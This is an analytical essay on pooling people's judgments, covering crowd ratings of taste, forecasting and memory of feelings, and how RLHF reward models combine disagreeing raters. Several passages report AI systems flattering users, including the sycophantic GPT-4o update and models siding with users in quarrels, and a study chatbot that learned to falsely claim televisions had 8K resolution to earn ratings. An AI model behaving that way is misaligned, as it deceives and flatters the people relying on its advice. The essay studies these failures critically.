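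The first experiment was small, with 33 women. The published abstract gives a sample of 25, perhaps because the first woman to meet each of the eight men had no earlier report to read. The women were students and may have had more similar tastes than a random sample of people. Part of the benefit could have come from learning how much people enjoy speed dates in general, rather than anything about a particular man. A researcher could test this by giving some women a rating of a different man. If their predictions improved just as much, the ratings would be useful for setting expectations but not for choosing whom to meet.

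Walsh and Ayton describe another experiment, by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson in 2006, in which one group received a prize and then did a tedious task. People in a second group, who knew that they would go through both, predicted how they would feel afterwards. Those who were told only what the prize was predicted badly, apparently because they imagined getting it and overlooked the task. Those who were told only how someone in the first group had felt predicted accurately, because that person's report already reflected the tedium.

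People seldom have only a report to go on. In the first of five studies, Walsh and Ayton asked staff and students at British universities to imagine living with a chronic illness for a year and predict their happiness on a scale from 1 to 9. Some read a description of kidney disease and dialysis, others read only that ten people with an unnamed condition had an average happiness of 6.5, and a third group read both. Across the 591 answers analysed, participants who saw only the patients' average predicted the most happiness, those who saw only the description predicted the least, and those who saw both fell in between. Even the group that saw only the average predicted happiness significantly below 6.5 for themselves.

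Walsh and Ayton concluded that people discount others' experience too much because they believe they are different from other people. In the later studies, the number of patients people were told about did not affect how much they discounted the average. Pooling more judgments in a larger survey therefore does little good if the people who could use it ignore its size.

But this study is weaker evidence of accuracy than the speed dates are. The researchers could not measure how happy the participants would have been with kidney disease, so they used 6.5 as their best estimate. Participants therefore counted as more accurate when their predictions were closer to a number they had just read. A false average of 3 might have pulled their predictions down in the same way. It could also be sensible for participants to discount the figure somewhat, since it came from only ten patients and the participants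 were mostly students, with a mean age of 21.

Gilbert and several colleagues returned to the subject in 2015. His publication list includes one paper subtitled "Asking a stranger can be as good as asking a friend" and another on how people in different cultures ignore others' opinions. If asking a stranger is as good as asking a friend, similarity of character may matter less than people suppose, at least for experiences most people react to in the same way.

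The stranger should have had the experience recently. In Craig Lambert's article *Pleasure by Proxy*, Gilbert explains that people are poor at remembering how happy they were, but can say how happy they are now. A survey about last year's holidays could therefore collect thousands of reports that memory has distorted in the same way. Mill's judges have the same problem, because they compare pleasures from memory unless they are enjoying one of them at the time.

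### Crowds with different tastes

A single report helped the women on speed dates. The average of many reports could help more, or it could hide differences in taste. Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2017) argue in *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste* that the benefit of averaging depends on how sharply people distinguish between options, how diverse the crowd is, and how similar its preferences are to those of the person choosing. Diversity helps because averaging doesn't cancel quirks that the crowd's members share. But if the crowd is too unlike the person choosing, cancelling its quirks doesn't help her.

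The researchers tested the idea in two laboratory studies. IESE Insight's *Taste Test*, a business school's summary, says that in the first study 108 people rated pieces of music from many genres. In the second, people watched clips from short films, predicted how much they would enjoy the full films, and then watched and rated them a week later. In both studies, simple averages of other participants' judgments helped predict an individual's tastes. Crowds of 10 to 15 people could be enough if they had the right balance of similarity and diversity.

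The film study is particularly useful because it compares predictions with later enjoyment. But it concerns ordinary pleasures, and volunteers watching short films in a laboratory may disagree less about them than people do about religion or having children.

Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, studied a much larger set of ratings, from a website where people had rated 100 jokes from −10 to +10. They selected 14,000 people who had rated every joke and, in a computer simulation, divided them into communities of 250. Each simulated person knew how she and the others in her community had rated between 5 and 75 of the jokes, and used the others' ratings to predict which of two new jokes she would find funnier. The researchers checked each prediction against that person's real ratings, and repeated the procedure 2,000 times with different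 communities and jokes.

They compared several ways of using other people's opinions. One was to average everyone's ratings. Another was to copy the person whose past ratings were most like one's own, whom they called a *doppelgänger*. A third was to average the ratings of the ten most similar people, and a fourth was to average everyone's ratings but give more weight to those of more similar people.

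People's senses of humour turned out to have little in common. The average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.11, and copying a random person predicted the funnier joke about 54 per cent of the time. A formula like the one for correlated errors shows how much averaging can help. If the correlation between any two people's ratings is r, the average of n people's ratings has this correlation with another person's:

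r × √(n/[1 + (n − 1)r])

When r is 0.11, one person's ratings correlate with hers at 0.11, the average of 15 people's ratings at 0.27, and the average of 250 people's at 0.33. A larger crowd could not do noticeably better, because the limit is √0.11, or about 0.33. Going from one person to 15 therefore provides about 70 per cent of the possible improvement. If the ratings roughly follow a normal curve, a correlation of 0.33 means that, given two jokes, the crowd picks the one she finds funnier about 61 per cent of the time.

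That limit arises because people who rate jokes can all be right about their own amusement and still be poor guides to someone else's. The raters estimating Ana's enjoyment of the choir were limited instead by making the same mistakes about her. Some of the disagreement about the jokes may also come from careless ratings, and researchers would have to ask people to rate the same jokes twice to find out how much.

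Averaging everyone's ratings predicted more than 70 per cent of choices correctly for the people with the most typical tastes, but did worse than chance for those whose tastes ran against the majority's. If someone's ratings have an average correlation of −0.05 with other people's, then by the same rough calculation, copying a random person would be right about 48 per cent of the time, and following the average of a large crowd only about 45 per cent. A larger group makes the predictions worse in this case, as it does in Condorcet's theorem when the judges are usually wrong.

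Such a person should look for others like her, but she needs enough experience to recognise them. After rating only five jokes, two people with unrelated tastes can easily seem to have very similar or opposite ones. Analytis and colleagues found that someone who had rated only a few jokes usually did best by averaging everyone, or everyone whose tastes seemed at least slightly similar. Giving more weight to similar people, or following the ten most similar, started to work better than averaging everyone only after about 15 jokes. Methods that relied mainly on averaging worked best for more than four-fifths of people when they had the least experience, but for only 10 per cent when they had the most.

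Copying the one person whose taste seemed most similar almost never worked best, even for someone who had rated 75 jokes. The closest match among 249 people probably seems so similar partly by luck. Averaging the ratings of several similar people reduces this problem. The best number to average was about 100 for someone who had rated few jokes and about 30 for someone who had rated 75.

These results suggest that an average is a sensible guide for a newcomer with fairly ordinary tastes. They don't support using one average for everybody permanently, especially if it keeps serving the same people badly. In *“Taste typicality” is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2022) found that people with atypical tastes in images also tend to have atypical tastes in sounds. A town that chose both its murals and its concerts by average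 ratings might disappoint the same residents with both.

### What friends and relatives can confirm

It is easier to check whether someone enjoyed a joke than whether her life is going well. She can say how satisfied she is, but *The Validity of Well-Being Measures* (2019) notes that there is no gold standard for deciding whether she is right. Researchers therefore ask people who know her, called informants, to rate her satisfaction, and see whether their ratings match hers.

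People's ratings of their own well-being agree moderately well with ratings by informants who know them. The average correlation was 0.42 across 44 independent samples with 8,897 participants in total. Agreement was higher for life satisfaction and happiness than for positive feelings, and lowest for negative feelings, perhaps because people often hide them. It was also higher when researchers used several informants instead of one, as we would expect if averaging removed some individual errors.

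If self-ratings and informants' ratings are equally accurate and their errors are independent, a correlation of 0.42 between them implies that each correlates at about 0.65 with the person's actual well-being, because 0.65 × 0.65 is about 0.42. Averaging a self-rating with one informant's rating would raise this to about 0.77. Averaging it with the ratings of three equally accurate informants, whose errors are also independent, would raise it to about 0.86.

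However, the correlation of 0.42 doesn't show how accurate either rating is. It would be the same if self-ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with well-being and informants' ratings had only 0.50. In that case, an equally weighted average of the two could be less accurate than the self-rating alone. Shared errors could also produce some of the agreement. A man who tells everyone he is fine, and has partly convinced himself, may rate his well-being too high, and his wife may do the same because she believes him.

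A third rater can help to separate these possibilities, as in the case of Ben, Carla and Dev, but only if the errors are independent. Suppose a daughter's rating of her own life correlates at 0.42 with each parent's rating, and the parents' ratings correlate at 0.60 with each other. If we assume the errors are independent, these figures imply that the daughter's ratings correlate at 0.54 with her well-being and each parent's at 0.77. But the parents may agree mainly because they discuss her with each other. The calculation would then wrongly treat the daughter as the poorest judge of her own life, much as Dawid and Skene's method treated the wheelchair users.

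Schimmack (2024) used ratings by several people in five datasets to allow for both random and systematic errors when studying how personality affects life satisfaction. A cheerful friend, for example, might rate both a woman's character and her life highly, which would make the two seem more closely related than they are. Comparing the friend's rating of her character with another person's rating of her life avoids this problem, but it doesn't remove a mistaken impression that both people got from her.

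What an informant needs to know also depends on how well-being is defined. *The Validity of Well-Being Measures* defines it as the match between a person's actual life and her ideal life, so an informant has to know what the person wants as well as how cheerful she seems. Someone who wanted to be a doctor may laugh often and still fall well short of her ideal, and a colleague who knows only about the laughter will overrate her life. If hedonism is true, the colleague's impression may be more useful than that definition suggests.

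### How to test whether pooling works

A pooled estimate must beat more than its average member, because it does so automatically. For any set of estimates:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates

Suppose the right answer is 50 and three people say 60, 70 and 80. Their average is 70, which has a squared error of 400. Their individual squared errors are 100, 400 and 900, which average about 467. The difference of about 67 is the variance of their estimates. The group's average has a smaller squared error than its members do on average, even though all three people overestimated and the one who said 60 was much closer.

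A more demanding test would start with a specific question, such as how much retired people will enjoy an evening class. Researchers could ask many raters to predict how much several hundred retired people about to start different classes would enjoy them. The people taking the classes would also predict their own enjoyment, then report it by phone during a class, before memory could distort it. The raters should not see these reports before making their predictions.

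The researchers could then compare the reports with the averages of one, five, 25 and 100 randomly chosen raters. If the error kept falling as they added raters, and the larger averages predicted enjoyment better than the participants' own forecasts, that would be good evidence for pooling. The averages should also beat a guess that everyone will enjoy every class equally. If 100 raters did no better than five, the raters would probably be making many of the same mistakes or missing the same differences between participants.

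If raters overestimated enjoyment by about 12 points in every class, researchers could subtract 12 from future predictions and test the correction on new people. If raters overestimated it for shy participants and underestimated it for outgoing ones, the average error might be zero even though the pooled prediction was wrong for nearly everyone. Researchers should therefore report the results separately for different kinds of people, including those with unusual tastes.

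A good result would support pooling only for questions much like the ones tested. Raters who can predict whether someone will enjoy a pottery class may still be unable to predict whether she will be glad she had children. Some questions can't be tested this way, because a newborn can't report her pain and no one can live the same decade both as a diplomat and in her home village. Researchers would then need sources of evidence that err for different reasons, such as a nurse who watches a newborn's face and a monitor that records her heart rate. Agreement between them would be better evidence than agreement between two nurses with the same training, though hunger can also change both a baby's expression and her heart rate.

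## Whether what people approve is what benefits them

Priya asks a chatbot whether to leave her job and open a café. It encourages her, and she clicks the thumbs-up button. Suppose thousands of people rate similar answers the same way, and that they are a fair sample of users with no shared misconception about cafés. Pooling their ratings will accurately estimate how much people approve of such answers. The estimate may still be a poor guide to whether the answers benefit them, because a thumbs-up can mean several different things.

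Priya's rating of the chatbot's answer could reflect expected pleasure, present pleasure, remembered pleasure or desire. She may expect to enjoy running a café. She may have enjoyed reading the answer, which praised her plan. She may trust the chatbot because she remembers enjoying a holiday it suggested last year. Or she may want to leave her job and endorse any answer that supports her, whatever she expects to feel afterwards.

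A hedonist would count the minute of pleasure Priya gets from reading the answer, but would give far more weight to how she feels over the following years. A desire theorist would ask what she wants, or would want if she knew how many cafés close. Sidgwick complained that common opinion confuses what people desire with what they enjoy, and psychologists have since measured how much the two can differ.

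### Forecasts, memories and cravings

Psychologists call the prediction of one's own feelings affective forecasting. In 1998, Gilbert and several colleagues reported a study of how tenure decisions, which either give American academics a permanent post or end their jobs, affect happiness. Assistant professors awaiting the decision predicted how happy they would be in the first few years afterwards, on a seven-point scale. On average, they expected about 5.9 with tenure and 3.4 without it. Among people who had received the decision in the previous five years, those with tenure reported about 5.2 and those without it about 4.7. The predicted difference was five times the reported one. The study compared two different groups, so it doesn't show that any particular professor's forecast was wrong. But if Priya resembles the professors who made the predictions, she is overestimating how much the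 café's success or failure will affect her.

Memory can mislead people even about something they have just felt. In 1993, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and three colleagues had 32 volunteers hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for a minute. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in the same water for a minute and then for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. When the volunteers had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

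The usual explanation is the peak-end effect, in which people's memory of an experience reflects its worst (or best) moment and its end, but hardly its length. If the pain reached 8 out of 10 in both trials but fell to 5 by the end of the longer one, averaging the worst moment and the last gives 8 for the shorter trial and 6.5 for the longer. On this explanation, 69 per cent of participants chose the longer trial, which involved more pain, because they remembered it as less painful.

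People can also want something more while enjoying it less, as happens in addiction. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for this in chatbot users in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions differed in how hard they tried to befriend users, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings and showing an interest in them. The researchers created these differences by finding a pattern in the model's internal activity that went with such behaviour and adding or subtracting different amounts of it.

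In the first session, people rated the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people's sadness when conversations ended grew by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster with the warmer versions. The researchers used this sadness as their main sign of wanting the chatbot. By that measure, 23 per cent of participants came to want it more while liking it less.

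Sadness is an imperfect sign of wanting, because people can be sorry to say goodbye to something without craving it. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. But users of the warm versions also scored about 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future. A developer who took their continued interest as a sign of enjoyment would have missed that their enjoyment was falling.

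### Raters who contradict themselves

Some ratings may express none of these things, because the rater has no settled view. To find out how common this is, Ghafouri and colleagues examined two sets of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. The researchers used a program to find pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistent scores in 20 per cent of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent of 673 in PluriHarms. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, though the requests differed only in wording.

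The figure of 36 per cent exaggerates the problem. It comes from 100 people's ratings of only seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs one request was more harmful than the other. When both requests meant the same thing, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29 per cent of cases and by more than 30 in 17 per cent, which is still a lot of inconsistency.

On average, the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters judged requests 13.2 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. The paper's abstract describes this gap as a shift in the mean rating. But if both halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the mean by only about 6.6 points. Even so, removing the highly inconsistent raters changed nearly one in five majority verdicts.

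Ghafouri and colleagues take the gap as evidence that inconsistency is more than random noise, but the gap may have a simpler explanation. Someone who answered at random would average 50, so if attentive raters scored most requests well above 50, careless raters would look lenient without holding a more permissive view. The researchers also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters makes a better reward model. A rater who approves every flattering answer is consistent but not necessarily right.

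### Training on approval

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them when it shouldn't. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how common it is and how it affects people. Their work appeared in *Science* in March 2026, according to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026). They took 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on who was in the wrong. The voters had blamed the writer in every case, but 11 AI models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average.

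In one of two experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or did not. Those who used the affirming chatbot were afterwards more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

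The experiment measured intentions straight after a conversation, so it doesn't show that anyone lost a friend. Some participants may also have had nothing to apologise for. But the affirming chatbot's users can hardly all have been in the right, and they still preferred it.

A developer that trains on such ratings risks making its model more flattering. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

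Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a small number of users had tried it and seemed to like it, while some of the company's expert testers had said it felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and finished releasing the update on 25 April, but began withdrawing it three days later and afterwards called the launch "the wrong call". Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier statement in which the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

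OpenAI did not separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes, and its account includes no measurement of users' welfare. The account also describes only one case in which a few testers judged better than the users did. We would need to know how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

### Ratings after the consequences

Priya could rate the chatbot's advice again after running the café for a year. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict its results, and that the advice itself influences the prediction. A chatbot can therefore earn a high rating either by helping the user or by making her too hopeful.

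The proposed solution is to show raters the consequences before they rate. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so a second model simulates what the user does next and how it turns out. This model may predict badly, but if it isn't given the conversation, the chatbot can't improve the predicted outcome just by sounding optimistic.

In the main test, a chatbot advised customers who were choosing between three products. A customer who needed 8K resolution, for example, had to rely on the chatbot to learn which televisions had it. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that did not meet the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so paying £800 when £600 would have been enough scored 0.75.

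During training, another language model stood in for the raters. When it rated conversations immediately, its satisfaction ratings rose as training went on, but the customers' scores fell. The chatbot learned to claim, for instance, that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with either a chatbot trained this way or one trained on ratings given after the consequences were simulated. The shoppers rated the chatbot, and those who had bought something learned whether the product met their requirement. They then rated the chatbot again and decided whether to return the product.

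| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after consequences |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings did not reveal that one chatbot was misleading its customers. Among that chatbot's users, the first rating did not correlate significantly with how well they had chosen.

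This is good evidence that early approval can hide a bad outcome, but the researchers chose an outcome that was easy to recognise. Shoppers could check whether a television had 8K resolution, but Priya might run her café for a year and still not know whether she was right to open it. Shoppers who didn't buy a television got no new information, so those the chatbot had wrongly dissuaded from buying a suitable one had no new reason to lower their rating of it. Priya would be in the same position if a chatbot had talked her out of opening the café.

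### Liking a chatbot and being better off

Several trials have measured users' well-being as well as their opinion of a chatbot. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, talking to a warm version improved people's mood by about 2.5 points more than talking to a cold one. But at the end of the month, the two groups hardly differed in emotional health, which combined measures of depression, anxiety and general well-being. The margin of error was only ±0.05 standard deviations, so any lasting effect on emotional health was probably tiny.

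Following advice is a stronger sign of approval than clicking a button. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about three-quarters of the first group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but their well-being was no higher than the control group's, and it had dipped for a while after the conversation. A single conversation may be too short to change much, though, and 60 per cent of the control group also said they had followed advice.

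*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially about negative topics. It leaves open whether the benefit lasts.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found signs that sycophantic chatbots have a downside. In their longest study, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or used no chatbot. People who used the sycophantic one felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In a separate study, 500 people tried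 all three kinds without knowing which was which, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

It is hard to say how much the lower satisfaction matters. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so users of the sycophantic chatbot may have had equally good friendships and judged them by a higher standard. Their satisfaction with their social lives is also a rating, and could be misleading for the same reasons as their approval of the chatbot. A hedonist would want to know whether these users enjoyed their time with friends less as it happened.

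### The case for approval

Defenders of relying on approval can reply that the alternatives are worse. If a developer overrides its users' ratings, it has to decide what is good for millions of people it has never met. The teachers who banned sign language from schools for the deaf also thought they knew better than deaf people what was good for them. An adult who has had a bad day may also want encouragement from a chatbot rather than criticism. On a desire theory, she benefits from getting it, at least if she knows that the chatbot encourages everybody.

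They can add that many of the failures come from asking users a bad question too early. Kirk and colleagues found that people rated the warm versions as more engaging and likeable than the cold ones, but not as more helpful. A developer who had asked only about helpfulness would rightly have expected little lasting benefit from the warmth. Later ratings exposed the misleading shopping assistant, and most of the warm versions' advantage in engagement had disappeared after 20 sessions. In each case, the user remains the judge, and no expert has to overrule them. A rating given after the event is a practical approximation to the informed desires that Brandt and Railton described.

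This reply is convincing about shopping but less so about personal advice. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, asking about helpfulness would not have been enough, because people also found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful. Waiting does not help if the consequences stay hidden. If a chatbot persuades someone not to apologise, they may lose a friend and never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship. Delayed ratings also depend on memory, which led most of the volunteers in the cold-water experiment to choose the more painful trial. People also change while they wait. Patients adapt to illness, and users may endorse a chatbot because they have come to depend on it.

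Paternalism is also a stronger objection to overriding people's choices than to studying how those choices affect them. A developer could discover that a flattering model leaves most people worse off, tell its users so, and still let them choose it.

### Comparing ratings with what happens later

A developer needs to know whether the versions of a chatbot that people like more also leave them better off. To find out, the developer would have to assign people to different versions at random, as Kirk and colleagues did, but with more versions and a longer trial. A correlation between users' happiness and their ratings would not be enough, because cheerful people may rate everything highly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes another four-week trial, with 981 people, that measured both psychosocial outcomes and users' perceptions of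 a chatbot.

Suppose researchers randomly assigned people to 20 versions of the chatbot for a year. At the end of each conversation, participants would rate its likeability and helpfulness. They would report how they felt at random moments during the day. After three months and again after a year, they would say whether they were glad of the advice, given what had happened since. Friends who did not know which version a participant was using could describe how she was getting on, and the researchers could record facts such as whether she had kept her job. Nobody can see what would have happened to Priya if the chatbot had been more critical, but random assignment would let the researchers compare how people like her fared with more and less critical versions.

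The researchers would then compare each version's average rating with its users' average outcomes. If people did better with the versions they had rated more highly at the time, immediate approval would be a good guide to what benefits them. The researchers would need to look closely at the highest-rated versions, because training selects for whatever earns the highest ratings. Ratings and outcomes might rise together across 17 of the versions, because people dislike useless answers, while the top three earned their ratings through flattery and produced the worst outcomes. A developer that chose the highest-rated version would then pick one of the three worst for users.

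If later ratings matched the outcomes and immediate ones did not, developers should wait before asking for ratings. If neither matched, they would have to measure the outcomes directly. But how the versions ranked might depend on which outcome the researchers used. If people who used one version enjoyed their days more but gradually lost touch with their friends, a hedonist and an objective list theorist could agree on every measurement in the trial and still disagree about whether that version was a success.

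## How a reward model combines raters who disagree

Even if every rater knows what is good for her and chooses accordingly, a developer still has to combine the choices of people who benefit from different answers. Developers usually fit one Bradley–Terry score per answer to everyone's comparisons together. The highest-scoring answer isn't always the one that gives people the most welfare on average.

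Suppose raters compare two answers to the same question, A and B, and each answer has a utility from 0 to 1 that measures how much it benefits a given rater. For 60 per cent of raters, A has a utility of 0.6 and B has a utility of 0.5. For the other 40 per cent, A has a utility of 0 and B has a utility of 1. The average utility is 0.36 for A (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0) and 0.70 for B (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1). B is nearly twice as good on average, but most raters slightly prefer A. If every rater always chooses the answer that is better for her, A wins 60 per cent of comparisons and the reward model gives it the higher score.

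### Adding up the wins

With two answers, the reward model gives the higher score to the one that wins more comparisons. With three or more, it gives the higher score to the answer with the higher Borda count. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what the equation implies for RLHF.

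Let P(y, z) be the share of raters who choose answer y over answer z, and let σ be the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the gap between two scores. At the best-fitting scores, a tiny change to any one of them no longer makes the raters' choices more probable. If raters compare every pair equally often, setting the derivative for y's score to zero gives:

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y, z), adding up over every other answer z

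The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for y if it is compared once with every other answer. The right side is the number it would get on average. The fitted scores therefore reproduce each answer's total wins, but not necessarily its result against any particular other answer.

If we count an answer's comparison with itself as half a win and add it to both sides, the left side becomes f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all answers z, including y. The function f is the same for every answer and increases with t, so an answer with more total wins, which the Borda count measures, must have a higher score.

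Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options. Option A gives 60 per cent of people a utility of 10 and the rest 0. Option B gives 90 per cent of people a utility of 3 and the other 10 per cent, who all get 0 from A, a utility of 1. Option C gives everyone a utility of 2. The average utilities are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C. If people choose consistently, the best-fitting scores are about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first.

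| Comparison | Share who choose the first option | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 46% |
| A or C | 60% | 74% |
| B or C | 90% | 76% |

In every pair, the majority chooses the option with the higher average utility, but B gets the top score because it beats C so often. The scores match A's total (120 per cent in both columns) but predict that A will lose to B, although most raters choose A. No single set of scores can match all three results.

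The proof assumes that the analyst has enough data to know the true shares and that the model can give each answer whatever score fits best. It also assumes that both answers in each pair come independently from the same pool. If some answers appear more often than others, wins against them count for more. Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly, because they learn from a small number of comparisons and must score texts that no rater has seen.

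Uneven sampling is likely because language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer. If the pool in the example contained three versions of A, and raters were indifferent between them, each version would win 54 per cent of its comparisons with a random member of the pool, and B would win 52 per cent. A would come first, although nobody's preferences had changed.

A's supporters could also make A win by lying. If a fifth of them said they preferred C to B, B would lose enough contests to fall behind A. Paid raters seldom know enough about each other's answers to try this, but people in an organised campaign might.

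Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over answers that some people love and others hate. The result can be a reasonable compromise or a bland answer that nobody likes much. They add that many developers first replace the raters' split with the majority's choice. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat, regardless of the margin. This rule would choose A in the three-option example, but the worse answer in the 60–40 example.

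### Why more consistent raters can make the verdict worse

People don't always choose the answer that is better for them, especially when there is little between the two. Suppose each rater in the 60–40 example follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with her own utilities, multiplied by a number β, as the scores:

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−β × (her utility from A − her utility from B)))

The number β measures how consistently people choose what is better for them. If it is 0, they choose at random, and as it grows, they make fewer mistakes.

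| β | Larger group choosing A | Smaller group choosing A | All raters choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 42% |
| 10 | 73% | less than 0.01% | 44% |
| 20 | 88% | less than 0.01% | 53% |
| No mistakes | 100% | 0% | 60% |

A higher β makes every rater more accurate about her own welfare, but it can make the pooled verdict worse. The pooled choices correctly favour B when β is 10 and wrongly favour A when it is 20, with the change at about 16.

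At β = 10, the larger group's frequent mistakes show that the choice hardly matters to them. When they become more consistent, those mistakes become rarer, and their slight preference looks like a strong one. The smaller group cares ten times as much, but its members already choose B almost every time and can hardly choose it more often.

When β is small, the formula is close to the straight line ½ + β × (difference in utility)/4. Averaging this line over raters gives a result that depends only on their average difference in utility, so the pooled choices follow average utility closely. For β = 1, the line gives A a win in 41.5 per cent of comparisons, and the exact figure is 42.3 per cent.

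This kind of noise is evidence of how strongly people feel only because they waver more when an answer matters less to them. A rater who clicks at random is also inconsistent, but their answers aren't evidence of how strongly they feel. Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters to test how this affected the majority verdict. Doing so could remove either careless answers or evidence that people hardly care.

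Even unlimited, noise-free comparisons may not reveal which option is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations choosing between an option worth 0 to everyone and a riskier one. In the first population, half the people gain 3 from the riskier option and half lose 1, so it is worth 1 on average. In the second, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so it is worth −1 on average. Both populations split evenly between the options, so no method that uses only their choices can tell them apart.

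They also describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A chatbot trained on everyone's comparisons will mention the grant less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users but very harmful to those who need the money.

Disagreement doesn't always cause this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted scores rank options by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across options and have the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for each option. Differences in taste between several similar jokes might come close to meeting these conditions. The Pell Grant example doesn't come close, because the grant divides people far more than an ordinary piece of advice does.

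Training can turn a small error in the scores into a large change in behaviour. At β = 20, A's score in the 60–40 example is only 0.11 higher than B's. In the usual theory of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(k × its score), where a larger k lets the language model move further from its original behaviour. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training and k is 20, it will give A about 91 per cent of the time after training.

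A developer could instead ask people to rate how much each answer benefits them. A model fitted to those ratings by ordinary regression would estimate 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B, provided everyone used the scale in the same way. When rating health, patients and the public often use the scale differently.

### How much average welfare a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible damage with distortion, a concept from voting theory. A method's distortion is the best attainable average utility divided by the average utility of the option the method selects, for whichever population makes this ratio highest. In the 60–40 example at β = 20, the ratio is 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9.

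They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that people choose according to the formula above with the same β. For the main bounds, they also assume unlimited comparisons, though each person may make only one. They analyze one prompt at a time, which leaves out any mistakes a reward model makes on unfamiliar prompts.

With one comparison per person and many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

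(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

If people choose an answer worth 0 over an answer worth 1 only one time in a hundred, β is about 4.6 and this minimum is about 2.34. The proof uses a population whose comparisons don't reveal the best option. For example, suppose 19 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from one special option and nothing from the others, while everyone else gets nothing from the special option and 0.1 from each of the others. At β = 4.6, the minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one almost cancel, so every comparison splits about evenly. The special option has an average utility of 0.19 and the others 0.08, but a method can only pick it out by chance.

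Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of the Borda count, and so of RLHF when nothing limits how far training can move the model, is at most the square of that minimum. They also showed that this distortion is at least roughly β when β is large. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) narrowed the gap by proving an upper limit of twice the minimum, or β × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

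| β | Minimum for any method | Borda limit, 2025 | Borda limit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
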